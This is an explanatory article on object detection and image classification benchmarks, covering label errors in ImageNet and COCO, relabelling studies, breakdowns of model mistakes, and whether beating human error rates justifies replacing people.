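Since ILSVRC ended, researchers have mostly tested detectors on COCO (Common Objects in Context), which has 80 classes. LVIS uses the same photographs but has 1,203 classes, many of them rare. Both benchmarks average mAP over ten overlap requirements, from an IoU of 0.50 to 0.95, and researchers usually report the result as a percentage. ILSVRC required an IoU of only about 0.5, so a score of 57 on COCO does not mean a detector is worse than one that scored 0.73 in ILSVRC.

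The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, according to Jocher and colleagues. They take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor, fast enough for live video. Each size scores 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than its counterpart in an earlier version, YOLO11. Slower detectors score higher. Zhuofan Zong and colleagues had already reported 66.0 in 2023 for a large one, Co-DETR, so a user who needs quick answers still gives up several points of accuracy.

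Multimodal language models can also draw boxes by writing the coordinates in their reply. They usually give no reliable confidence score for each box, so evaluators cannot plot a precision-recall curve. Evaluators instead report F1, defined as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both precision P and recall R are high.

*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such models on COCO, LVIS and VisDrone, a set of drone photographs full of tiny objects. It averaged F1 for boxes over the same ten overlap requirements. In a separate test, the models only had to place a point on each object.

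| Model | COCO, boxes | COCO, pointing | LVIS, boxes | VisDrone, boxes | VisDrone, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundAnything-VLM | 63.7 | 84.9 | 56.6 | 40.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 82.2 | 55.0 | 37.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 62.8 | 72.1 | 53.3 | 41.6 | 59.0 |
| Grounding DINO (a specialized detector) | 60.6 | 70.4 | 52.6 | 34.5 | 39.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores 19 points higher on COCO when it marks objects with points than when it draws boxes around them, so much of its apparent error comes from imprecise boxes rather than missed objects. Even its pointing score is only 65.6 on the drone photographs, so small objects remain hard to locate.

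These models compare much better with specialized systems here than on ImageNet-1k, where GPT-5.4 made about three times as many errors as the best classifier. The prompts may be one reason. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the prompt named the classes present in the photograph, so the model only had to find them. A robot entering an unfamiliar room would also have to work out which classes are present.

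Language models are still weak at drawing very precise boxes. Jiang and colleagues' model, Rex-Omni, divides the image into 1,000 steps in each direction and predicts each coordinate as if it were a word. Ordinary training counts 32 as a wrong word when the true coordinate is 33, although the box has barely moved. The team therefore added a second stage of training that rewarded overlap with the true box. This raised F1 from 68.2 to 72.0 at an IoU of 0.5, mostly by removing wrong boxes, but F1 at an IoU of 0.95 was almost unchanged, at 15.9. DINO-Swin-L scored 75.6 and 25.4 at the same two thresholds.

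### Whether disagreement between annotators sets a ceiling

ImageNet-1k has some wrong labels, and detection datasets have the further problem that people draw different boxes around the same object. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) argues that this disagreement limits the score any detector can reach, and that the best detectors are already near the limit on LVIS.

Two people had independently annotated 5,000 of the LVIS images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one person's boxes as the correct answers and the other's as a detector's predictions, then calculated mAP in nearly the usual way. They gave every human box the same confidence score and repeatedly swapped the two roles at random. The average mAP over 1,000 random samples of 500 images was 65.1, with 95% of results expected between 62.6 and 67.5. Co-DETR scored 66.8 on the same images.

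Annotators most often disagreed about what an object was and whether to mark it at all. In one kitchen photograph, one of the two annotators mistook a window for a cupboard. One also drew separate boxes around parts of a cupboard that the other boxed as a single object, so no detector can match both sets of boxes.

The argument holds only if the 5,000 images are typical of LVIS and no single way of drawing boxes dominates. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge that if most annotators shared a habit, such as always including the drawers in a cupboard's box, a detector could learn it from the training images and beat the limit.

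There is also a more basic reason to doubt that agreement between two people is an upper limit. If each annotator is right about 80% of objects and their mistakes are independent, both are right about only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, but a perfect detector would match either of them on 80%. Detectors can also give doubtful boxes a low score, which average precision rewards. Human boxes that all have the same score don't get this benefit.

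The range of 62.6 to 67.5 is also wider than the uncertainty about the average, because it describes samples of 500 images. For all 5,000 images, the margin would be about √10 times smaller, or roughly 0.8 points either way, and Co-DETR's 66.8 would lie slightly above the typical agreement between two annotators. The result is good evidence that annotator disagreement lowers detectors' scores on LVIS by many points, but it doesn't establish that detectors can't score higher.

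Detectors are much further from the estimated limit on the other two datasets that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compared. On TexBiG, a set of document pages, the best score was 49.8 and the estimated limit was 80.3 to 83.5. On VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, the best score was 31.4 and the estimated limit was about 44 to 50. These limits are rougher because some images had more than two annotators, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, and converted it with the fitted formula mAP = 0.836 × alpha + 0.197. For perfect agreement the formula gives 1.033, which is above the maximum possible mAP of 1. Even so, the gaps of more than 30 points on TexBiG and more than 10 on VinDr-CXR are too large to be explained by annotator disagreement alone.

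Better annotation can also change the limit. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced COCO-ReM, a corrected version of COCO. They used Segment Anything, a model that traces objects, to redraw outlines that annotators had drawn as rough polygons, and checked every outline in the validation set by eye. They also added missing objects, which raised the total from 36,781 to 40,689.

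All fifty detectors tested scored higher on COCO-ReM, although all had been trained on the original COCO outlines. Redrawing those outlines raised the average for four strong detectors from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding missing objects then lowered it to 55.5. Scores fell for 11 of the 80 classes, including scissors and dining tables. The original outlines filled in the holes in scissor handles, and the detectors had learned to do the same. They had been getting credit for copying the annotators' mistakes, which is how a detector could exceed a limit based on human agreement.

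COCO-ReM does not directly test the LVIS estimate, because its scores measure outlines rather than boxes and cover 80 classes rather than 1,203. Its Segment Anything outlines may also favour detectors that draw in a similar style, despite the manual checks. Nearly all of the gain came at strict overlap thresholds (IoU of 0.75 or more). At 0.5, where a rough outline is enough, Singh and colleagues found similar scores on the old and new versions, so the old version's imprecise outlines explain little of the error that remains when a user needs only an object's approximate location.

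## What the remaining errors consist of

The best ImageNet-1k classifier's answers still differ from the original labels on about 9% of the photographs. In some cases the label is wrong. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same. Other photographs have several right answers, such as one showing a strawberry and an apple. The remaining differences are the classifier's mistakes, some subtle and some obvious to anyone.

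### How researchers relabelled 50,000 photographs

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet-1k validation set from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to remember the full list. Before labelling a group, an annotator wrote a definition of each class based on its images. Some class names turned out to be misleading. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

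The annotators then drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a person would notice straight away. They had first marked every visible object, but the results depended too much on how hard each annotator searched for tiny ones. Image recognition models suggested boxes and class names, which the annotators could accept or ignore. In a second pass, still under way in August 2026, they rechecked their work with suggestions from multimodal language models.

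One review found the original label wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12% of the set. Of these, 2,763 show one object from the class list, 1,387 show several, and 1,886 show none. No answer could be right for this last group, which makes up 3.8% of the whole set. Of all the images, 33.3% show objects from more than one class.

The new labels also contain errors. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the suggestions may have influenced them. In an earlier trial by Kisel and colleagues, annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs, and accepted the model's answer, fully or in part, about half the time.

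### Why estimates of wrong labels differ

The ILSVRC organizers' own check had found almost no wrong labels, but people who see just one proposed label tend to accept it if it looks plausible. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show a photograph labelled "quill" that is really of a feather boa, an error that is easy to spot once both names are on the screen. Their own relabelling, known as ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), therefore showed people several names at once. So did Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The resulting estimates still differ widely:

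| Relabelling | Images that people checked | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 5.8% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | 10.0% or 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 12.1% |

Northcutt and colleagues used a classifier's predictions to pick out 5,440 suspicious images and showed each one to five online workers. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors. This is a lower bound, because the workers did not check the other 44,560 images. But the total includes 597 photographs in which most workers saw both the labelled object and another one. Without these, the share of wrong labels is 4.6%.

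Beyer and colleagues collected label suggestions from six models. If all six models agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without a check, so they could not catch an error that all the models had learned. Five people judged the suggestions for each remaining image. This left 3,163 images with no accepted label, which Beyer and colleagues discarded. Among the other 46,837, the original label was wrong for 10.0%. Counting the discarded images as wrong raises the share to 15.7%, the figure that Guo (2026) uses in *Hard or Mislabeled?*.

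The two full relabellings also differ on which labels are wrong. Guo leaves out the images that the ReImageNet annotators were unsure about, which puts ReImageNet's share of wrong labels at 11.1%. The two relabellings then differ on whether the original label is wrong for 14% of images, so they both reject it for only about (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) / 2 = 6.4% of images. The 12% figure is the best single estimate because people checked every image, but it depends on many close decisions.

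On easier test sets, even a few wrong labels can matter. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 54 wrong labels among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about as many as the 50 mistakes the Vision Transformer made on that set in 2020. Detection sets have both wrong and missing annotations. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked PASCAL VOC, removing or correcting existing boxes and adding missing ones.

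### Why corrected labels help GPT-5.4 but not EVA-02

Volkov and colleagues scored systems on the new labels by multi-label accuracy, the share of images for which the answer matches any of the objects judged to be present. They left out the images with no valid class. EVA-02's accuracy hardly changed, from 91.33% to 91.38%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 72.54% to 77.64%. The reason becomes clear when the images are split by whether the original label was right:

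| Images | Number | EVA-02, new labels | GPT-5.4, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid class, original label right | 28,685 | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Several valid classes, original label right | 15,279 | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| One valid class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several valid classes, original label wrong | 1,387 | 29.8% | 40.2% |

EVA-02 is 16 points ahead on images where the original label was right and about 10 points behind where it was wrong. Its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, so it learned many of the same mistakes. If training photographs of one kind of snake are often labelled as another, a model that fits those labels well will repeat the error, which will count as correct under the original test labels.

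In the earlier relabelling of 625 classes by Kisel and colleagues, EVA-02's gains and losses nearly cancelled. It was right on 90.13% of images by the old labels and 90.04% by the new ones, but on only 84.37% by both. Its answers therefore changed from right to wrong on about 5.8% of images and from wrong to right on 5.7%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 3.6% and 9.6%.

All the lost credit comes from the 2,972 images in that set that showed a listed object but originally had the wrong label. EVA-02 had given that wrong label for about 1,800 of them (61%), compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The pattern is even stronger for the 1,886 images in the full set with no valid class. EVA-02 matched the recorded label on 75% of these, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4. The EVA-02 figure comes from subtracting its errors on the other 48,114 images from its total, which leaves about 460 errors on these images.

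Classifiers also learn which of several correct answers is usually the label, which raises their benchmark scores without making their answers more useful. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a system choosing at random among the correct names would match this label 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers of 2020 matched it 71% of the time.

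GPT-5.4's five-point gain may be slightly overstated, because multimodal models supplied suggestions for the second pass of relabelling. But those suggestions can't explain why EVA-02 repeated so many wrong labels.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

When systems score close to the maximum on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the images that current systems get wrong. The harder test also collects mislabelled images, because a system that identifies one correctly is marked wrong. Guo measured this effect by testing 66 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet labels, on the validation set. All 66 failed on 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 whose labels could be clearly judged using ReImageNet, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

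All 66 classifiers failed on 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those images were mislabelled. Since 11.1% of the whole set was mislabelled, every classifier failed on about 21% of mislabelled images (0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111), compared with 1.7% of correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889). A mislabelled image was thus about 12 times as likely to cause every classifier to fail. A further 26% of the images on which all 66 failed had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, the kind of image that the builder of a hard test wants.

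Of the images that a single older network, ResNet-50, gets wrong, 28% have a wrong label. Each time Guo tightened the criteria for selecting images enough to halve the number left, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this kind, takes about half of its 10,980 images from ImageNet. Guo matched most of these to their originals and found that for 32% of them, none of the answers the test accepts was correct. Accepting ReImageNet's classes as well raised the best system's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when Guo also stopped giving credit for wrong original labels and left out images with no valid class, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. As with EVA-02, label errors had lowered the system's score on some images and raised it on others.

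Careful checking by people can prevent much of this. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but its builders then had people select clear pictures of single objects. One annotator relabelled 200 of its images without seeing the models' answers. Of the 140 on which the annotator reached a verdict, 10% were mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet itself. This evidence is weak because, depending on the 60 undecided images, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

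Guo also tested 36 other models on the validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. The models' accuracy was 22% overall and 44% on the 444 images for which both relabellings confirmed that only the labelled class was present. Some photographs are therefore understandably hard to classify, but a low score on a test built from failures is weak evidence of how often a system will fail on ordinary pictures.

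### What a panel found in one model's mistakes

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed review of individual mistakes. It covers those made by ViT-3B, a large Vision Transformer from Google, on 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had listed several acceptable answers. The model's top-1 error was 10.5% by the original labels but 3.7% when any acceptable answer counted as correct, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

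Five reviewers studied all the remaining errors. Earlier researchers had never assessed 221 of the answers, because no earlier model had given them. The reviewers accepted 140 of these as correct or found the label to be wrong. In one case, a model answered "bagel" for a photograph of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". In another, the reviewers used a bridge in the background to identify the city, then looked up its taxis to confirm that a yellow car was a taxi. After a second round of review, 378 mistakes remained, and the error rate fell to 2.1%.

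Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 64.0% | a wall clock called a sundial |
| Similar object from outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | a chinchilla called a hamster |
| Misleading surroundings | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor but no computer |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | a stove called a hamper |

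They also graded the mistakes by severity. A mistake was major if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was minor. About 41% of the mistakes were major, which is roughly 154 of the 20,000 images.

The team judged a mistake's category separately from its severity, so confusing two similar classes could still count as a major mistake. From the major mistakes, the team selected 68 that at least three of four strong models had made, and 36 of these were confusions of similar classes. The team also found that no small group of classes accounted for most of the mistakes. Most confused pairs occurred only once or twice, so extra training on a few classes would not remove many mistakes.

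The panel also reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, which made fewer mistakes than ViT-3B, but some of them were new. Its top-1 error was 9.1%, and the panel counted 249 mistakes, 36% of them major. In the count made before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but failed on 170 images that ViT-3B had got right. Upgrading a system can therefore cause failures in cases that used to work, even when the overall error rate falls.

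Two models are too few to show whether severe mistakes become rarer as accuracy improves. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues used a program they wrote to sort the mistakes of 962 models into categories similar to the panel's. As accuracy rose, there was a rapid fall in the share of mistakes that the program could not explain by a similar class, an unusual example or misleading surroundings. Its category matched the panel's for 73% of the ViT-3B mistakes that it could explain. However, it treats every confusion of similar classes as minor, so its results don't show that obvious mistakes of that kind are disappearing.

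The panel reviewed only the images that ViT-3B had been scored as getting wrong. If the model repeated a wrong label, its answer counted as correct and nobody reviewed it. The drop from 3.7% to 2.1% therefore comes from removing false errors, and the lower figure still leaves out real errors where the model's answer matched a wrong label.

### How a 9% error breaks down

EVA-02's top-1 error on all 50,000 images is 9.3%, or about 4,640 images. Combining the studies gives a rough breakdown:

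| Part of the reported error | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, EVA-02 right | 1,400 | 2.8% |
| No valid class in the photograph | 460 | 0.9% |
| Several right answers, EVA-02 chose a different one from the label | 920 | 1.8% |
| Minor mistakes | 1,100 | 2.2% |
| Obvious mistakes | 760 | 1.5% |

The first row is the number of mislabelled images that EVA-02 got right by the new label, which is 35.6% of 2,763 plus 29.8% of 1,387. The second is the remainder calculated earlier for images with no valid class. The minor and obvious mistakes total about 1,860 images, on which EVA-02 was wrong by both the original and the new labels. About 1,390 of these had a correct original label. The other 460 or so are an estimate, which assumes that EVA-02 matched neither label on 11% of the mislabelled images, as in the smaller set of Kisel and colleagues. The split between minor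 and obvious mistakes is based on the panel's finding that 41% of mistakes were major. The third row is the rest of the 4,640.

About 60% of the reported errors are not mistakes by the classifier. Peychev and colleagues, who used a different set of corrected labels, likewise found that missing labels explain up to 60% of top-1 errors.

EVA-02's reported error rate is 9.3%, but the errors it counts are real mistakes on only 3.7% of the images. The model also repeated the dataset's wrong label on about 2,290 images that showed some other listed object, which adds 4.6%. The total is about 8.3%, close to the reported rate only because removing the false errors and adding the missed ones nearly cancel out.

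These numbers are approximate because the severity split comes from a different model and nobody has graded the 2,290 hidden mistakes. Some of them may not be mistakes, since ReImageNet's annotators could have chosen the wrong species. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel researched each case at length and accepted many answers that a quicker check would have rejected.

### What this means for a buyer

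A reported error rate can include correct answers that were counted as mistakes because the labels are wrong or incomplete. It can also leave out real mistakes if the system has learned the same errors that are in the labels. This is most likely when the training and test labels come from the same source, as they often do when a company splits its own records in two.

Wrong labels can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong system. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks repeated label errors more often than smaller ones. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of models, but they calculated that a small network, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 when scored on correct labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. The labels in company records can easily be that much worse than ImageNet's.

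Even with accurate labels, multi-label accuracy can make a system look better than it will be in use, because it gives credit for naming any object in the picture, while a user may care about a particular one. On photographs with several valid classes, EVA-02 named the largest object only 59% of the time. Volkov and colleagues also cropped photographs so that each contained exactly one labelled object, and EVA-02's error rose from 8.6% to 22.2%. Part of that increase probably comes from the unfamiliar framing, because EVA-02 was trained on whole photographs.

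Severity has to be judged for each use, because the panel's grades describe how obvious a mistake is to a person, not how much harm it does. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for a similar edible one could count as minor on that scale, while calling dough a jigsaw puzzle, an obvious mistake, would do little harm in a photo album.

A buyer with a labelled test set should therefore have someone recheck both the answers marked wrong and those marked correct. Suppose a system has a 9% error on 10,000 photographs. Rechecking only the 900 apparent errors would show how many are real and how serious they are, but would miss any mistakes among the 9,100 answers marked correct. If 5% of those are wrong, about the rate estimated here for EVA-02, there are 455 more errors, and a random sample of 400 of those answers would contain about 20. The checkers should see several possible answers for each photograph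 without knowing which one the system gave.

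## Whether beating human error is the right standard

Many people judge a system's remaining errors by asking whether a person would make fewer. For ImageNet-1k, the usual human figure is a top-5 error of 5.1%, which comes from one person's answers on 1,500 photographs. The best systems fell below that figure in 2015.

### Where the 5.1% figure comes from

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a contest photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. Annotators chose five classes per photograph, so the same top-5 rule applied to them and to the systems. The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, a member of the team.

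| Who answered | Practice images | Test images | Human top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Either of the two | | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

In the last row, which the team called an "optimistic" human, an image counts as correct if at least one annotator got it right. That gives the pair up to ten guesses, and in real use somebody would have to know whose answer to accept. The 2.4% comes from only five images that both annotators got wrong, and the team thought two of those had wrong labels.

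Practice made a large difference. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class in the list. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people without such training had error rates of 11% to 26% on the same test, with a median of 19%. They were not a random sample, but AlexNet's 16.4% error rate in 2012 was already below that median.

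The human error of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so its standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 0.0057 and its 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 6.2%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by a Microsoft team (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), reported the first result below the human figure. Its top-5 error, for a combination of six networks, was 4.94%, which is well inside the interval. Measuring one person precisely enough to confirm a gap of 0.16 points would take more than 70,000 images, or about 1,200 hours at the annotators' pace of one image a minute. The interval also accounts only for the choice of images, and a different person could have scored very differently.

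Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision "on object recognition in general". Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people.

The error rates of later contest winners did fall below the interval, starting with 3.57% at the end of 2015, so these systems clearly beat Karpathy on this test. But 22 of his 76 errors occurred because he didn't think of the right class or had seen too few examples of it. Without those, his error rate would have been 54 / 1,500, or 3.6%. Much of the gap between him and the 2015 winner could therefore reflect his unfamiliarity with the classes.

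### What five trained people scored in 2020

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) provides the best human comparison on ImageNet-1k. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a guide to 431 easily confused classes and could look at 100 training images per class. They then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the ImageNet-1k validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by closely following the original procedure. The team scored the answers by multi-label accuracy.

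The table gives error rates for the five people and for FixRes, the best of the 72 models tested, which was trained on a billion Instagram photographs.

| Who answered | ImageNet-1k, all classes | 590 object classes | 118 dog classes | ImageNetV2, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 8.1% | 3.0% | 25% | 8.9% |
| Labeller B | 5.3% | 1.7% | 22% | 6.1% |
| Labeller C | 3.8% | 0.9% | 20% | 3.3% |
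| Labeller D | 4.3% | 1.2% | 16% | 5.2% |
| Labeller E | 2.7% | 1.2% | 13% | 3.5% |
| FixRes | 4.5% | 5.0% | 8% | 10.4% |

The object and dog columns are for ImageNet-1k. The dog column is calculated from the error rates that Shankar and colleagues give with and without dogs. FixRes, for example, had an error rate of 4.5% with dogs and 4.0% without, so its error rate on dogs alone was (4.5 − 0.882 × 4.0) / 0.118, or about 8%. The sample held only about 118 dogs, so the dog figures could be off by five to eight points.

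Of the five people, three made fewer errors overall than FixRes and two made more. All five did better than FixRes on objects and worse on dogs, so the overall error rate depends on how many of the classes are dog breeds. With 12 dog classes instead of 118, labeller B would also have made fewer errors than FixRes, and only labeller A would have made more.

The labellers had some advantages. Labellers A, B and C had reviewed labels for the same photographs earlier, but then avoided the photographs for six months. D and E had never seen the photographs and still beat FixRes. All five helped decide afterwards which answers to accept. To limit bias, they could not look up their own answers, and they judged model answers mixed in with the human ones.

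Newer models have since caught up. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored labeller E on the same 1,000 ImageNet-1k images with their corrected labels, and compared the result with the two models whose mistakes they had reviewed:

| Who answered | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| ViT-3B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Greedy Soups | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

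On objects, labeller E made about six mistakes and Greedy Soups about seven. Overall, Greedy Soups made about 12 fewer mistakes than labeller E, which is close to what sampling error could explain. The comparison favours people, though, because labeller E was the best of the five labellers on these same images. By 2022, then, models matched a well-trained person on this test and were probably ahead.

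### How human and machine mistakes differ

Two observers with the same error rate can fail on entirely different photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors that Karpathy and GoogLeNet made on the same 1,500 images and listed the main causes:

| Cause | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Annotator did not think of the class | 18 | |
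| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | |
| Object very small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Toy, drawing, statue or shadow | 0 | 6 |

Human and model errors also differed sharply in Shankar's 2020 study. All five human labellers mislabelled 10 of the 2,000 photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabelled 27, of which 19 showed objects. Only two photographs were in both groups.

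Some of the old weaknesses remain but are smaller. On photographs with one valid class, Volkov and colleagues found that EVA-02's error rate was 8.5% overall but 12.7% when the object was a toy, drawing or other imitation. GPT-5.4 made many more errors overall, but imitations raised its error rate by only about two percentage points.

Researchers measure the overlap in mistakes with error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often they would be by chance, given their error rates:

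error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An error consistency of 1 means that two classifiers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 images and both wrong on 30, an agreement of 92.1%. Chance alone would give 88.8%, so they agreed 3.3 percentage points more than chance out of a possible 11.2, an error consistency of about 0.30. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on unusual images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and recent models.

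Such numbers should be compared with a human baseline, because people also differ from one another. For the two annotators of 2014, the same formula gives 0.23, but they shared only 204 images, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses this problem.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of human answers. People and models had sorted increasingly blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures into 16 everyday classes. The study grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy, to compare equally hard conditions. The models were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures. On distorted pictures, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. Models trained on pictures paired with text came closest to matching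 people's mistakes, while the mistakes of convolutional networks had almost no overlap with people's under heavy blur or noise.

The same pattern appears with images other than photographs. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), networks that read values from charts had average errors about a quarter to a third as large as people's, but their mistakes showed little agreement with people's.

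Xu and colleagues argue that human-like mistakes make a system more predictable. A supervisor who has worked with people knows to double-check dog breeds, but may not think to check the system's label for a clearly visible letter opener. Mistakes that differ from a person's can also be useful, because a person and a system may catch each other's errors. The images that Karpathy and GoogLeNet both got wrong made up only 2% of the total.

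### From a lower error rate to replacing a person

"The system makes fewer errors than a person, so it can replace the person" is a valid argument only with some further premises:

1. The test is the same task as the job.
2. The test images are like the images in the job.
3. The system's mistakes cost the same as a person's.
4. The people tested are the ones who would do the job.
5. They had the time and context that they would have at work.

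Few jobs consist of choosing among 1,000 fixed names. A shop assistant identifying a spare part can also say that it isn't in the catalogue, or ask to see the other side. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A person may have the underlying ability but score badly because of how the test works, as Karpathy did when he forgot that a class existed. Someone in favour of replacing people with machines could answer that employers pay for performance. If the job is to sort items into a long fixed list, forgetting a class is a real mistake. That argument holds for narrow jobs that resemble the test, but it doesn't support a general claim that machines see better than people.

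The images in use may differ from those in the benchmark even when the task is the same. In Shankar's experiment, every person's error on ImageNetV2 was within about one percentage point of their error on ImageNet-1k, while FixRes's error rose from 4.5% to 10.4% and its rank fell from fourth of six to last. This is serious evidence against relying on a tie measured on benchmark images. It doesn't count against replacing staff with a system in general, because an employer can test both on pictures from the workplace, and a newer system may lose less accuracy when the images change.

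Some mistakes also do more harm than others. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes were obvious, whereas trained people mostly confused similar animals. Suppose a person makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 images, 15 of them obvious, and a system makes 200, 80 of them obvious. If an obvious mistake does ten times as much harm as a subtle one, the person's mistakes do 15 × 10 + 285 = 435 units of harm and the system's do 80 × 10 + 120 = 920. The system makes a third fewer mistakes but does more than twice the harm. Other uses can favour the system. In a wildlife survey, confusing two similar species ruins the count, and people without special training are worst at telling such species apart. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people therefore can't be assumed to do less harm, though it may still prove acceptable once someone has counted each kind of mistake and estimated its harm.

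The verdict often depends on which people the system is compared with. GoogLeNet's 6.7% error rate was worse than Karpathy's, better than the second annotator's and far better than that of most untrained people. Justifying the replacement of a specialist requires testing specialists, which none of these experiments did. Shankar's team consulted a dog show judge, but only about hard cases. However, the best expert is often unavailable. Volkov and colleagues conclude from their relabelling work that a multimodal language model alone does better than crowd workers without substantial training, though they did not run a timed contest between the two. Private photo albums would realistically go untagged without an automated system. The same choice of comparison arises with self-driving cars, because sober, attentive drivers have a different crash rate from drivers as a whole.

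Time and context also affect the human score, so test conditions could make people look either better or worse than they would be at work. Shankar's labellers took a median of 26 seconds per image, but some images took up to 40 minutes. About 77% of the ImageNet-1k photographs had a median labelling time of a minute or less, and on those the five people's error rates were between 0.5% and 2.4%, compared with 3.8% for FixRes. People at work may know where a picture was taken or be able to walk closer, and a test with single photographs removes these advantages. However, many jobs allow only a second or two per item, for hours at a time, and a tired inspector may do much worse than a researcher who can take breaks.

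These objections show that a benchmark comparison rarely provides the evidence required to support the argument, but they don't show that a person is the better choice.

### What a fair comparison requires

People and systems should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends for tests of general AI ability. The paper also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for estimating what people in general can do, but an employer should test the people who do the job now, at their normal speed and with the information they normally have. If the system will have less information than they do in use, it should also have less in the test.

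The person and the system should label the same images, drawn from the place of use, because sharing images makes the comparison more precise. In 2014, GoogLeNet failed on 72 images that the human annotator, Andrej Karpathy, got right, and he failed on 46 that GoogLeNet got right. If the two had been equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 2% of the time. Treating the two error rates as if they came from separate sets of images gives about 4%.

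An estimate of human error depends as much on the number of people tested as on the number of images. The five labellers of 2020 had an average error of 4.8% on ImageNet-1k. If they were a random sample of trained people, the 95% interval for the average error of trained people would be about 2.3% to 7.4%. Most of that width comes from differences between the labellers, so showing the same five people more photographs would hardly narrow it.

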